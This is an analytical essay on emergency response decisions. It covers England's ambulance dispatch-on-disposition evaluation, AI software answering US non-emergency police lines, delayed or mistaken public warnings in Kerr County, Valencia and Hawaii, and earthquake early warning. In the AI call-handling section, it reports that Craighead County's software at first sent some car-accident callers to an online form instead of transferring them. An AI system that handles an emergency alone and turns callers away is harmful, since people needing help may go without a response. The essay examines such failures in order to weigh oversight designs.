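Under the 60-second rule, both ambulances are already with patients when the third call comes in. If ambulances are sent only after the assessments, the dizzy patient waits two minutes longer and the patient who fell waits until a vehicle is free, but the man in cardiac arrest waits ten minutes less.

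A dispatcher could divert an ambulance that was still on the road, but this would recover only part of the loss. If the third call had come at 2:30, the first ambulance would have been driving for two minutes by the time the handler recognised the arrest. If it had to come back past the base, it would arrive two minutes later than if it had never left, and the dizzy patient would have to wait for another vehicle.

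If the base had had a third ambulance, sending the first two early would not have harmed the man. The benefit of waiting therefore depends on how often an unnecessary dispatch takes the last nearby vehicle. That possibility raises *Cw*, the cost of a wrong action in the decision rule, which must include the harm to whoever calls next.

### The Sheffield comparison

Turner and colleagues compared four services that introduced the policy in October 2015 with four that kept the old rule. They used weekly data from October 2014 to April 2016 and adjusted for season, existing trends, demand and the hours ambulances lost waiting at hospitals. They found broadly similar results when they added London and South Western, the two services that had started early. NHS England says that safety monitoring over the whole programme covered more than 10 million calls.

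The table shows estimates from the main comparison of how the policy changed each measure. Green 2 calls are lower-priority calls that still need a visit.

| Measure | Red 1 | Red 2 | Green 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from call to assigning a vehicle | 12 seconds longer | 60 seconds longer at first, then falling slightly | 288 seconds longer |
| Median time from call to arrival | No significant change | No significant change | 149 seconds longer |
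| Time within which 95% of patients had a response | Falling by 9 seconds a week | 167 seconds shorter, then falling by 8 seconds a week | No significant change |
| Service's own vehicles assigned per incident | 0.10 fewer | 0.06 fewer | 0.12 fewer |
| Service's own vehicles arriving per incident | 0.06 fewer | No significant change | 0.02 fewer |

For Red 2 patients, dispatchers assigned a vehicle about a minute later, but it typically arrived no later, most likely because a suitable vehicle was more often free nearby. The slowest Red 2 responses became almost three minutes faster, but the median wait for Green 2 patients grew by about two and a half minutes. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation Report on Dispatch on Disposition* (2016), a letter to the health minister about the interim results, called the slower Green 2 responses unexpected but not a safety issue.

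The share of Red 2 calls that met the eight-minute target also rose, by 6.6 percentage points. But the policy had started the clock up to two minutes later, so a vehicle that took just as long to arrive after the call could now meet a target it would previously have missed. Since the median time from call to arrival didn't change, much of the rise may come from the later clock, though Turner and colleagues regard the rise as a real gain. The reduction in the length of long waits is better evidence, because Turner and colleagues measured those waits from the call itself.

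They estimated that the policy would free 10,243 vehicles a week across England. Medical Xpress' *Study shows new ambulance service standards could lead to a better response* (2017) reports a figure of up to 750,000 a year, which seems to include later changes to the call categories. The same method gives a reduction of only about 1,200 a week in vehicles that arrived, so most of the 10,243 would have turned back on the way. Avoiding such a trip makes an ambulance available for some extra minutes, rather than for the length of a whole job.

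The services reviewed safety incidents every week and reported none that they attributed to the policy in almost 21 months. One service investigated a delayed response and concluded that the call taker had caused it. Jonathan Benger, then NHS England's national clinical director for urgent care, said in *What's next for England's ambulance services* that no patient among 14 million had come to harm. Incident reports can't establish that, because they record only harm that someone notices and connects to the delay. A patient who deteriorates during three extra minutes on the telephone may look much like one who would have deteriorated anyway. Turner and colleagues call the lack of any detailed assessment of patient outcomes a major limitation.

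### Limits of the comparison

The services were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and each group had only four. New rosters, extra managers or the attention that comes with a national pilot could all have improved the pilot services' figures, and the analysis could adjust only for measured factors. Results also varied between the pilot services, with no consistent direction on most measures.

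Some of the benefit came from pilot services getting worse more slowly than the others as demand rose. That difference is an effect of the policy only if the pilot services would otherwise have worsened as fast as the others. The pilot services also used both the early questions and the longer assessments, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

NHS England could have dealt with much of this by introducing the policy to services in a random order, since almost all of them had it by the end of 2016 anyway. Even so, the fall in vehicles assigned per call is fairly convincing, because it appeared in all three groups of calls and would be expected if dispatchers stopped sending vehicles before they knew what was needed. The effect on arrival times is less certain.

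### Emergencies that the first questions miss

The most serious objection is that some patients who need an ambulance immediately will have to wait for one. In the four services with pooled figures, the first questions put 68% of cardiac arrests into the group for immediate dispatch, so the other 32% risked waiting for further assessment.

Some of these patients' hearts had not yet stopped during the call. In South Western, almost half the arrests among callers with chest pain happened after the crew arrived, and no question about breathing could have detected those. The early questions can speed up recognition. After London introduced them in January 2017, its average time to identify a likely arrest fell from 65 to 35 seconds.

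Turner and colleagues estimate that the same improvement across England could save 272 more lives a year, assuming it would get ambulances to cardiac arrests 30 seconds sooner. London's figures cover suspected arrests, many of which turn out to be something else, and in the main comparison dispatchers took 12 seconds longer to assign a vehicle to Red 1 calls. The estimate is therefore better treated as a possible benefit of the questions than as a count of lives saved to weigh against missed cases.

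Some control-room staff told the evaluators they were frustrated at holding back a vehicle when they "knew" a call would turn out to be Red. They can send one early under the clock rule, but doing so starts the clock. Of the control-room staff who answered the question, 78% thought the extra time had made assessment and the choice of response category more effective.

### Targets and reclassification

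A few staff also complained that the policy was another way of manipulating the performance figures. This objection became stronger in 2017, when NHS England replaced Red and Green with four new categories. The target for the average response time is seven minutes in Category 1, which covers threats to life, and 18 minutes in Category 2, which covers emergencies such as strokes. Roughly half of all calls previously had an eight-minute target, so a service could now meet its targets without its ambulances arriving any sooner. The Category 2 clock also starts about two minutes into the call on average, so a patient whose recorded response time is 18 minutes has typically waited about 20.

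NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme Review* (2018) reports that average arrival times across all calls changed very little after the targets were relaxed. Every category now has a standard, including the less urgent calls that used to have none. If a patient needs to go to hospital, the clock stops only when the vehicle that will take them arrives, so sending a car first no longer stops it. Services also put more calls into the top two categories than planners had expected, which suggests they were not downgrading calls to ease their targets.

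The review did find that more callers seemed to be ringing back to ask when the ambulance would come, and these calls delayed the answering of new ones. Services responded with scripts that tell callers how long they are likely to wait.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

A specification from NHS England (2019) made the early questions compulsory for all services, and the four categories remain in use. In a spring 2026 speech (Department of Health and Social Care, *Health Secretary gives address on NHS performance*), the Health Secretary said that two services, North East and West Midlands, were within reach of the 18-minute standard, and that ambulances were reaching people with suspected heart attacks and strokes five minutes faster than a year earlier.

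Demand has continued to rise, with crews responding to a record 28,046 incidents a day in October 2026, 7.7% more than a year before, according to NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand*. *NHS in Crisis Before Winter Has Even Begun*, from the critical newsletter trusttheevidence (2026), described response times as worsening again in the figures published that November.

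Ambulances now lose far more time waiting to hand patients over at hospitals than they probably ever lost to hasty dispatch. The Association of Ambulance Chief Executives' *National Ambulance Data to September 2024* (2024) puts the loss in that month alone at the equivalent of 106,000 ambulance jobs. Dispatch on disposition was supposed to avoid about 44,000 vehicle assignments a month, most of them trips that would have ended early. Handovers have since become quicker. NHS England's *Patients handed over quicker despite 5-year high in number taken to hospital* (2026) reports an average of 28 minutes in one week of February 2026, down from nearly 36 in the same week of 2025. Such large changes in handover times make it hard to tell from recent response times how much the longer assessments still help, and no English service has kept the 60-second clock, which would have allowed a comparison.

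## AI call handling in American emergency centres

In a growing number of American emergency centres, software decides whether a caller needs to speak to a person at all, mainly on the ten-digit numbers that police and sheriffs publish for non-emergency calls. This decision is earlier and rougher than the one call handlers make in England, where they judge how urgent a call is before most ambulances leave. People still answer 911, the emergency number, and send the responders. But if the software wrongly handles a call alone, no dispatcher hears it in time to object.

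AI call handling appeals to the centres because the same staff often answer both emergency and non-emergency lines. Police1's *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers* cites estimates of 240 million 911 calls a year, and says that in some places over 60% of all calls are not emergencies. Many centres are also understaffed. In a survey of 1,379 centre staff cited in Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, 74% reported open positions.

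### What the software may do

On 911 calls, AI mostly assists the person who has answered. A March 2025 overview from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes it as a decision-support tool and gives examples. Nashville has used live transcription since June 2024. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software detects keywords and alerts supervisors, who can then monitor the call. Orleans Parish in Louisiana uses live translation. CISA says this lets staff process calls 70% faster because they no longer need an outside interpreter, but it doesn't explain how the improvement was measured. Some centres also use AI to summarise callers' statements for the dispatch software.

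The public may not know that emergency centres use AI on their calls. Seattle's fire department analysed medical calls with AI for more than two years before the public learned of it, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

On non-emergency lines, the software can do more on its own. It tells callers where the storm shelters are or how to get a police record, transfers them to other departments, and can take routine reports. In Anoka County, Minnesota, it asks about parking violations and writes notes, and a dispatcher checks the transcript afterwards.

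People still make the dispatch decisions. Intrado (2026), which sells 911 technology, says that no AI system has the authority to dispatch resources, close an incident or make any other real-world decision without explicit human authorisation. Intrado's position fits the 911 line better than the non-emergency line, because software that answers a caller's question and ends the call has in effect decided that nobody needs to come.

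### One call, step by step

Suppose a man calls his county's non-emergency number because his neighbour has fallen off a ladder and he isn't sure how serious it is. The steps below come from several centres' systems.

The software answers at once and then questions the caller. When a reporter tested the system in Ozaukee County, Wisconsin, for TMJ4's *Residents weigh benefits and concerns of AI assistant for non-emergency calls*, the voice introduced itself as "an automated AI assistant for the non-emergency line". In a demonstration for FOX 9's *Anoka County AI*, the software asked the caller to confirm a name and location.

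The man then mentions that his neighbour is breathing oddly. In Craighead County, Arkansas, the words that trigger an immediate transfer include "breathing", "emergency" and "fire", according to Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, which relays a report by the local station K8 News. The voice in Anoka County told the caller to stay on the line during the transfer. In San Diego County, the software can move a caller into the queue for 911 operators, according to Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls*.

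The greeting, the description and the transfer take some time, and the man loses more if he has to repeat everything to the dispatcher. In this example, the greeting takes 8 seconds, the description 12, the transfer 5 and the dispatcher's pick-up another 5. These times and those in the table are invented, except for the five-minute hold, which Steven Summerlin, who manages the 911 centre in Norfolk, Virginia, gave as an example.

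| Time until a dispatcher answers | AI answers first | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| A dispatcher is free | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Every dispatcher is busy | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |

When a dispatcher is free, the software delays the man's call by 25 seconds. When all the dispatchers are busy, it saves him three minutes by moving him into the 911 queue, where the first dispatcher to finish takes his call. Without the software, he would have waited on hold while dispatchers answered 911 calls, and none of them would have known his call was urgent.

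This saving depends on the software recognising the emergency. A caller who receives a calm but wrong answer may be less likely to dial 911 than one stuck on hold.

### When no dispatcher is free

Only a person can send help, so if no dispatcher picks up a transferred call, the caller keeps waiting by default. When the test caller in Ozaukee County asked how soon help could come on the line, he was told that it "can vary based on call volume". The wait is likely to be longest during a surge. CBS News' *Anoka County to start using AI dispatcher for non-emergency calls* describes a day when four buildings and an area of grassland were on fire and the county's dispatchers were overwhelmed. On such a day the software helps most by keeping routine callers away from the dispatchers, but the man with the injured neighbour still has to wait for a free one. While he waits, the software could at least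 collect the address and put it on the next dispatcher's screen.

*Improving 911 operations with artificial intelligence*, from the federal agency NTIA, describes a more drastic design for surges on the 911 line itself. After a building collapse, software would find the area producing the most calls. The telephone system would then play callers in that area a recorded message with safety and evacuation instructions, while callers elsewhere would reach a person. Callers who heard the message could confirm that they needed help. People trapped in the building would also hear the recording first. The harm would depend on how quickly they could get past it, and some might be unable to speak or press a key.

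### Crash callers sent to a website

The clearest documented error comes from Craighead County, where the software is called Lezle. Terra Summers, a dispatcher there, told K8 News that Lezle at first directed some callers reporting car accidents to file a report online. The county sends an officer to every car accident. Summers did not say how many callers this affected or mention any injuries.

A list of trigger words would not have caught these calls. "Two cars have hit each other outside my house" contains none of the three words that Summers named. Adding "accident" and "crash" would help with similar calls, but people describe emergencies in many ways. Callers in Copenhagen often described cardiac arrests misleadingly, even to trained staff.

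The software could instead transfer every caller whose problem might be urgent. As with the lane closure, a missed emergency is so much worse than a false alarm that even a small chance of an emergency would justify a transfer. But many of those callers would need nothing, and each would take up dispatcher time that the centre bought the software to save.

### Rolling it out in stages

Centres try to find such errors before the public does. In August 2026 Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported that Westcomm Regional Dispatch would introduce AI in phases, with support for several languages. The police department in Sparks, Nevada, is a better-documented case. Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*, part of a sponsored series, describes three stages:

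1. Dispatchers worked with the vendor to write rules for which calls the software should answer and where it should transfer the rest.
2. The department tested the rules with calls to the software for four months and adjusted them.
3. The software went live on the non-emergency number, and the department began monitoring the results.

Anoka County planned only about two weeks of trial runs. More testing would presumably help, but test calls reveal only the problems someone thinks to test for. A dispatcher who knows that every crash gets an officer may never think to check whether the software accounts for this. People will probably find rarer failures only by reviewing real calls after the launch. Lake County, Indiana, has a staff member checking the AI's work, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*.

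The police chief Christopher Ramos, in *Governing AI in emergency communications*, also recommends introducing AI in phases and warns that rushing could delay responses and cause preventable harm. Many agencies may not be ready to supervise the software. The software company PowerDMS surveyed 1,975 public safety workers and found that half of agencies had no AI policy and 66% had given staff no formal AI training (*New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI*, 2026).

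### Workload figures and missing safety figures

Nearly all the published results come from the centres or their suppliers, and they mostly measure how much work the software saves dispatchers.

| Centre | Reported result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Norfolk, Virginia | AI handles over 40% of non-emergency calls | The centre's manager |
| Craighead County, Arkansas | Non-emergency call load down 56% in 30 days | K8 News, relayed by Taylor |
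| Sparks, Nevada | AI answered 25% of non-emergency calls in its first two weeks, about 1,500 | The police department, in Police1 |
| Lake County, Indiana | AI answered over 35,000 calls in six months | The centre, in CBS News |
| Jefferson County, Colorado | AI processes up to 40% of calls on administrative lines | CISA |

The Sparks figures don't quite agree. The department received 160,000 calls in 2025, and 71% of them were not emergencies. At that rate, 1,500 calls would be about a third of the non-emergency calls received in two weeks, or about a quarter of all calls in that period.

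The larger problem is that calls handled without a dispatcher can include failures, even when their share is high. If someone reporting a crash in Craighead County hung up after hearing about the online form, that call would presumably have counted towards the reduction in workload.

These figures also do not show that 911 callers get help sooner. Summerlin told WTKR, in *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*, that emergency responses could eventually become faster, but he gave no data showing an improvement. According to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026), he also said that a typical shift already had enough people to answer both lines, even though 16 of the division's 83 positions had been vacant in August. If so, most 911 callers in Norfolk were probably not waiting long to begin with, and any gain would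 come on the busiest days.

Nobody has independently measured how safe AI call takers are. Neither of the two randomised trials in Lee and colleagues' review of AI in emergency medical dispatch tested one. Centres have not published what share of emergencies the software fails to transfer, so nobody can say whether the Arkansas error was unusual. They also have not published how long transferred callers wait, or whether the software does worse with callers who are upset or have strong accents.

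A centre could estimate how often the software misses an emergency by having staff listen to a random sample of the calls it handled alone and count those that needed a response. If they found none in 3,000 calls, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a thousand. The calls in Sparks averaged two minutes, so this would take only about 100 hours of listening. Even a rate of one in a thousand might be too high, because it would mean 50 to 60 missed emergencies in the 50,000 to 60,000 calls that Summerlin thinks Norfolk's system could handle.

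### What emergency communications staff would delegate

In December 2026, the trade site FireRescue1 published Carey's *Survey* (2026), an article about a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. According to its headline, 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure combines centres where AI already answers calls with those still considering it. It also may not represent American centres well, because the respondents were individuals and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

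Respondents said that AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, which centres have already been giving it. Respondents also broadly agreed that AI will never replace human public safety workers. That is a prediction about jobs, and it does not show whether they would let software decide that a caller needs no dispatcher, or send an ambulance when every dispatcher is busy.

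Other surveys give different numbers because their questions differ. Intrado says nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI. In the PowerDMS survey, which also covered police, prison and fire staff, 23% of respondents used it in their daily work.

### Alarms that arrive as data

Before AI call takers arrived, emergency centres were already giving machines limited permission to report incidents. Traditionally, when a burglar alarm went off, an employee of the alarm company rang the emergency centre and read out the address. Under the Automated Secure Alarm Protocol, the company's computer can send the details straight into the centre's dispatch software, which removes the telephone call and the risk of mishearing the address. The centre gives standing permission for the data to enter its system, but a dispatcher still decides whether to send anyone.

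A former dispatcher writing for Police1 suggests a similar route for AI chatbots, which currently can't contact 911 when a user seems suicidal. The chatbot company would send the emergency centre a standard message with the location, the time and a confidence score, and a supervisor there would decide whether to treat it as a call for help. The writer prefers this to letting chatbots dial 911, partly because software could mistake dark humour or song lyrics for a suicide note and send police to someone's home. Unlike alarm companies, chatbot companies often don't know the address where help is needed.

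## Public warnings that waited for sign-off, and one sent by mistake

A public warning goes to phones across a whole county or province, so a mistake affects far more people than sending one police car to a false burglar alarm. For that reason, governments usually let only certain officials send warnings. In Valencia, Spain, in October 2024, officials spent more than two hours deciding on a flood alert that a technician then sent in under three minutes. In Kerr County, Texas, in July 2025, a sergeant approved a flood alert a minute after the request, but it took at least 17 more minutes to go out. In Hawaii, in January 2018, one employee sent the whole state a false missile warning without anyone else's approval, and the state took 38 minutes to send a correction.

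### How a phone warning goes out

Whoever sees the danger, such as a fire crew or an engineer watching a dam, reports it and may ask for a warning. Emergency staff draft the warning and choose the area to alert. An official authorises the warning, and an operator enters it into the alerting software, checks it and sends it. In a small office, one person may do several of these jobs.

Some warning systems reach many more phones than others. Wireless Emergency Alerts in the United States and ES-Alert in Spain go to mobile phones throughout a chosen area. Kerr County used CodeRED, which sends texts and recorded calls. Its alerts reach only residents who have signed up (KSAT, 2025).

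Who can send a public alert also varies by place. Jorge Suárez, Valencia's deputy director of emergencies, told an inquiry committee of Spain's lower house, the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), that technicians in his region send crews to a wildfire at once, under protocols that amount to standing permission. But he said no technician would order a mass alert, confine people to their homes or call in the military emergency unit without authorisation from the director of the emergency plan, who is a politician or senior official. In Kerr County a supervisor in the sheriff's office could approve an alert, and in Hawaii the officer on shift could send one alone.

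### Kerr County: a quick approval and a slow alert

On 4 July 2025 the Guadalupe River rose before dawn and killed 119 people in Kerr County. Most of the times below come from testimony to state legislators, which The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. The rest come from a later Tribune article based on newly released county records.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 | The National Weather Service issues a flash flood warning |
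| 2:52 | An innkeeper makes the first 911 call about the flood |
| 3:30 | A family on a roof asks for rescue by air |
| 3:57 | First 911 call from Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp |
| 4:22 | The chief of a volunteer fire department asks for a CodeRED alert |
| 4:23 | A sergeant approves it |
| 4:40 | CodeRED tells people near the river in the Hunt area to evacuate or reach high ground |
| About 6:45 | The river peaks in Kerrville, downstream |

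According to KSAT, the dispatcher told the firefighter, "Stand by, we have to get that approved with our supervisor." After the recording came out, many reports attributed the delay to approval, and some gave much longer delays than the county records do. The Independent (2025) wrote that the first alerts seemed to have reached residents about an hour after the request, and that some people waited nearly six hours. Sheriff Larry Leitha testified that the alert went out 40 minutes after the sergeant approved it, which would be just after 5:00. These accounts may refer to different messages, or to when particular phones received them.

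In both official versions, approval took one minute of the delay. Neither the testimony nor the records cover what happened between approval and sending. The most likely reason for that wait is that the people who had to send the alert were busy. Two dispatchers were on duty that night, and recordings obtained by The Texas Tribune (2025) include more than 400 calls for help from across the county. Asking for approval may still have added more than a minute, because the dispatcher had to put the alert aside and return to it between calls. With standing permission and a prepared message, she might have sent it immediately, or the calls might have delayed her just as long.

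A much longer delay, ninety minutes, came between the first 911 call about the flood and the fire chief's request for approval. The county judge, who heads both the county government and its emergency management, was asleep at a lake house near Austin, and the emergency management coordinator was at home, ill and also asleep. They might have asked for an alert earlier if they had been awake, though they didn't hold up the sergeant's approval. In Kendall County, by contrast, the coordinator was awake at midnight, watching the weather and in touch with the sheriff's office.

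The forecasts had not led them to expect a catastrophe either. The coordinator testified that the forecasts resembled earlier ones that were not followed by flooding, and that the rain fell where there were few gauges. But the Weather Service had been sending increasingly serious warnings since 1:14. In the version of the sheriff's timeline reported by Ligon, who covered the hearing, the first of these warnings also went out on CodeRED. If so, subscribers had a general flood warning three hours before anyone asked for the evacuation message.

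The 4:40 message reached 1,113 users. People who had never signed up could not receive it, mobile reception along the river was poor, and many recipients were presumably asleep. According to a lawyer for the family that owned Camp Mystic, the river swept away one of the owners, his son and some campers around the time of the 3:57 call, so even an immediate answer to the 4:22 request would have come too late for them. People in Kerrville had two more hours before the river peaked there, but the message was addressed to the Hunt area.

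At the hearing, legislators discussed sirens, more river gauges and alerts that go out automatically as the water rises, much as earthquake warnings do. An automatic alert would not depend on an official being awake to ask for it, but choosing the water level that sets it off is difficult. The sheriff said the river often rises when it rains and called this "normal for our area", according to KPRC's *Kerr County Sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods* (2025). A trigger set low enough to give people time to leave could therefore produce many false alerts.

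### Valencia: two and a half hours over one message

The storm of 29 October 2024 killed 234 people in the province of Valencia, according to Europa Press' *El ICAV certifica a la jueza de la dana que el youtuber*. That afternoon the regional government convened its emergency coordination committee (Cecopi). Salomé Pradas, the regional minister for justice and the interior, chaired it.

Ferrer (2026), in *¿Qué pasó con el Es_Alert?*, summarises a ruling on the alert by Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge investigating how officials handled the flood. Together with Suárez's testimony, it gives this sequence:

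| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:15 | Suárez suggests a mass phone message for Utiel and Requena, two inland towns where people are stranded on roofs |
| 17:45 | He reads out a draft telling people to go to high areas immediately, after warnings that the Forata dam might fail |
| 18:00 | Pradas suspends the meeting to consider the options |
| 18:38 | A technician emails a new draft telling people to stay at home |
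| About 19:00 | The whole committee reconnects |
| 19:08 | "Stay in your homes" becomes "avoid travel" |
| 20:11 | The alert goes to the whole province |
| 20:57 | A second alert goes out |

The technician who sent the 20:11 alert was working from home. He took 2 minutes 36 seconds to cancel an earlier message and validate and send the final one, less than 2% of the time between Suárez's first draft and the alert.

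Officials spent the rest of the time on several questions. José Miguel Basset, then head of the provincial fire service, feared that the first draft would cause a stampede. Others wanted to tell the mayors first, so staff called a videoconference, but no mayor managed to join. Pradas doubted she had the legal power to confine people to their homes, although Suárez assured her that she did. The chief of staff of Carlos Mazón, the regional president, urged her not to confine the whole province. According to Ara's *The DANA judge*, Pradas could not reach Mazón himself between 18:30 and 19:43. She and the head of the provincial council also corrected the Valencian wording, though those involved say this took only a few minutes.

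Some of these concerns were reasonable, since a badly worded alert can hurt people and confining a province is a serious use of public power. But the wording adopted at 19:08 only advised people to avoid travel, which should have settled the legal question. The alert, which would not go out unless someone decided to send it, still took another 63 minutes. Nobody has established whom Pradas consulted in that time.

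#### Who could order the alert

The director of the region's flood plan makes the decisions on protecting and informing the public. In less serious emergencies, the regional minister delegates that role to Emilio Argüeso, the head of the emergency agency. Once the region declares "situation 2", the minister is in charge.

Pradas has said that the content of the message was entirely up to the technicians, and that she learned of ES-Alert only at 20:00. Suárez testified that the technicians had instructions not to send anything without the plan director's authorisation, and a second witness, in Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*, said they needed Pradas's authorisation. The judge sides with the technicians, partly because of a recording in which Pradas asks to see the next message before it goes out, according to El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cerca a Pradas* (2026). She also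 found that the alert needed no authorisation from the national government. National officials had telephoned during the break to ask why the region had not sent an alert, according to Diari València's *Head of Civil Protection Confirms Central Government Requested Es-Alert for DANA*.

An approval step should at least make clear who is responsible, but here the technicians say they were waiting for the minister, who says she was relying on them.

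#### What an earlier alert could have changed

Ruiz Tobarra believes officials could have sent the alert at about 17:20 and that the first draft would have been fully effective. El País' *La jueza rechaza el recurso de Pradas y mantiene su prueba caligráfica* (2026) reports that the great majority of the deaths came before 20:11. An alert sent in the late afternoon might therefore have reached many of those who died. But Suárez testified that at 17:15 he was proposing a message for Utiel and Requena, and that his later draft concerned the Forata dam. Towns along the Poyo ravine also flooded, and an alert meant only for people below the dam might not have reached them.

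Approval also made the message less useful. The first draft told people to get to high areas, but the version sent told them to avoid travel. Mazón's lawyer has argued in his defence that the 20:11 message would not have prevented most of the later deaths because it didn't tell people to go upstairs. According to Levante-EMV's *La jueza de la dana cree que la "tesis exculpatoria" de Mazón* (2026), the judge replied that this argument incriminates Pradas, who authorised the wording. The judge takes "high areas" in the first draft to mean upper floors, but some people might have got into their cars to look for higher ground.

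There were other failures besides late approval. Some people in the Utiel area had died before the committee met, so its decisions could not have helped them. The emergency line received 19,000 calls that day, and staff had no time to sort them for the committee. Pradas has argued that the regional government lacked the information to warn people, but the judge rejected this, according to Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas*. When a member of parliament asked Suárez whether an alert at about 18:30 would have saved lives, he said he couldn't know.

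#### The inquiry in late 2026

Ruiz Tobarra went further than Suárez in October 2026, when she found "clear indications" that the deaths in La Torre, a district of the city of Valencia, were avoidable (Europa Press, *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"*, 2026). She also thinks an alert telling people to go to upper floors could have saved lives (Barrionuevo, *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso*, 2026). She has not estimated how many lives an earlier alert would have saved across the province. Her findings are provisional, because she is gathering evidence and no court has tried the case.

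Pradas and Argüeso remain under investigation. Mazón is a member of the regional parliament, so only the region's high court can investigate him. It declined, saying he had no legal duty to protect the public that day. In November 2026 Ruiz Tobarra refused to open a general investigation of the mayors for the same reason, according to *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida* (Marco, 2026). But she is looking into the failed meeting about the Forata dam, which seems to be the videoconference that no mayor joined.

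The investigation now runs until the end of April 2027. The judge is still trying to find out who Mazón's chief of staff exchanged messages with, and when (Plaza, 2026, *La jueza de la dana prorroga la investigación hasta abril de 2027*).

The region has since sent at least one alert much earlier. On 28 September 2025, it sent an ES-Alert before a storm arrived, shortly after the national weather agency issued a red warning, according to Ara's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment* (2025). Some alerts sent that early will prove unnecessary, because storms can weaken or change course.

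### Hawaii: a missile warning during an exercise

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones and broadcasters in Hawaii carried a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to take shelter and ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, published its findings three months later in *Report and Recommendations, Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, January 13, 2018 False Alert* (2018).

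The state's emergency agency was running a missile exercise as the night shift handed over to the day shift, and the two shifts' supervisors had misunderstood each other about it. A supervisor played a recorded script, and the officer who could send alerts took it for a real attack. The FCC found that he had failed to hear or properly understand the instructions marking it as a test, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. AP (2018) reports that his colleagues understood it was an exercise. The FCC has since advised agencies not to use "this is not a drill" in exercises.

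Hawaii's own investigators also blamed weak management controls and poorly designed software, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

Staff realised the mistake very quickly, but the state had no plan for correcting a false alert, according to Next TV's *FCC: Human Error, Lack of Safeguards Led to Hawaii's False Alarm*. Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* says the agency first told the public on social media, at 8:20. A correction went out over the alert system 25 minutes later.

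### What the second person should check

Hawaii's agency afterwards required a second employee to sign off before an alert goes out. This rule would probably have prevented the false alert, because the officer's colleagues knew they were in an exercise. It works less well when both people have heard the same misleading message, or when one trusts the other without checking.

The decision rule shows why a second check suits missile warnings and what could make it harmful. Suppose an officer mistakenly tries to send 100 missile warnings for every real attack, and the second person stops 95 of them but would also wrongly block a real warning 1% of the time. Ignoring the delay, the check is worthwhile if failing to warn of a real attack is less than 9,500 times as bad as a false alert. That is a generous margin, but a missile could kill tens of thousands of people who might have taken shelter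 if warned. The second person therefore has to be available at all hours and should refuse only on clear evidence, such as knowing that an exercise is under way.

In practice, Kerr County already had two people involved, a dispatcher and a sergeant, and the sergeant took a minute to answer. In Valencia, many more people were in the room and could object to anything. A second person can check in seconds whether the danger is real and whether the text and area are the intended ones. Before an emergency, officials can settle which legal power to use, whether to tell the mayors first and how to spell a word in Valencian.

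A region could approve a short text in advance for each kind of danger and give the duty technician standing permission to send it when stated conditions hold. Dam failure would be an obvious place to start. During the meeting Suárez had to ask colleagues to bring him the Forata dam's emergency plan, which contained simulations showing water four to seven metres deep in some towns. The plan could also have held an approved message telling people in those towns to go upstairs. That message would not have covered flooding from the ravines unless someone had prepared for that too.

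### Permission to cancel

It can be safe for one person to send a correction even when the original alert requires two. Someone who has just sent a missile warning during an exercise, and whose colleagues confirm that it was an exercise, has very strong evidence that the warning is false. A prepared correction could then go out within a minute or two. If Hawaii had corrected its false warning in 2 minutes instead of 38, the warning would have stood for about 5% as long, but the harm would have fallen by less because some people panic or drive dangerously in the first seconds.

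Announcing that a real danger has passed should require a slower check than retracting a message sent in error. If someone wrongly cancels a flood alert, people may go back down to their garages as the water arrives. An agency could let any trained officer retract a mistaken message, but require a second person or a report from the field before it declares a real emergency over.

Quickly correcting a mistaken alert reduces the harm it does, as quick reopening did for the lane closure. But it would only partly have addressed Basset's worry in Valencia, because a correction cannot undo injuries from a stampede.

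## Earthquake warnings and automatic train braking

Earthquake warnings can't wait for the sign-off that Valencia's flood alert needed, because damaging shaking often arrives within seconds of the first detection. On the US West Coast, software detects an earthquake, estimates which areas will shake and issues the warning by itself. Some railways use the same data to slow trains automatically. People choose the thresholds and permitted actions beforehand and decide afterwards when trains may run normally again.

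### Seconds between two waves

An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the ground. The P wave rarely does damage, and the slower S wave brings most of the strong shaking. Sensors near the source detect the P wave and transmit the data far faster than either wave travels, so people farther away can get a warning before the S wave reaches them.

Suppose the P wave travels at 6 km a second and the S wave at 3.5 km a second, which are typical speeds for shallow rock. The P wave takes 3 seconds to reach enough sensors, and the software takes 1 second to estimate the earthquake's size and location. Sending the data and delivering the alert adds at least 2 seconds and typically about 5 (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025, *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*). The times below are measured from the start of the earthquake.

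| | 30 km away | 100 km away |
|---|---|---|
| S wave arrives | 8.6 seconds | 28.6 seconds |
| Alert arrives with typical delivery | 9 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Warning with typical delivery | None | 19.6 seconds |
| Alert arrives with the fastest delivery | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Warning with the fastest delivery | 2.6 seconds | 22.6 seconds |

With typical delivery times, nobody within about 32 km of the earthquake's source gets a warning in time, and the shaking is usually worst there.

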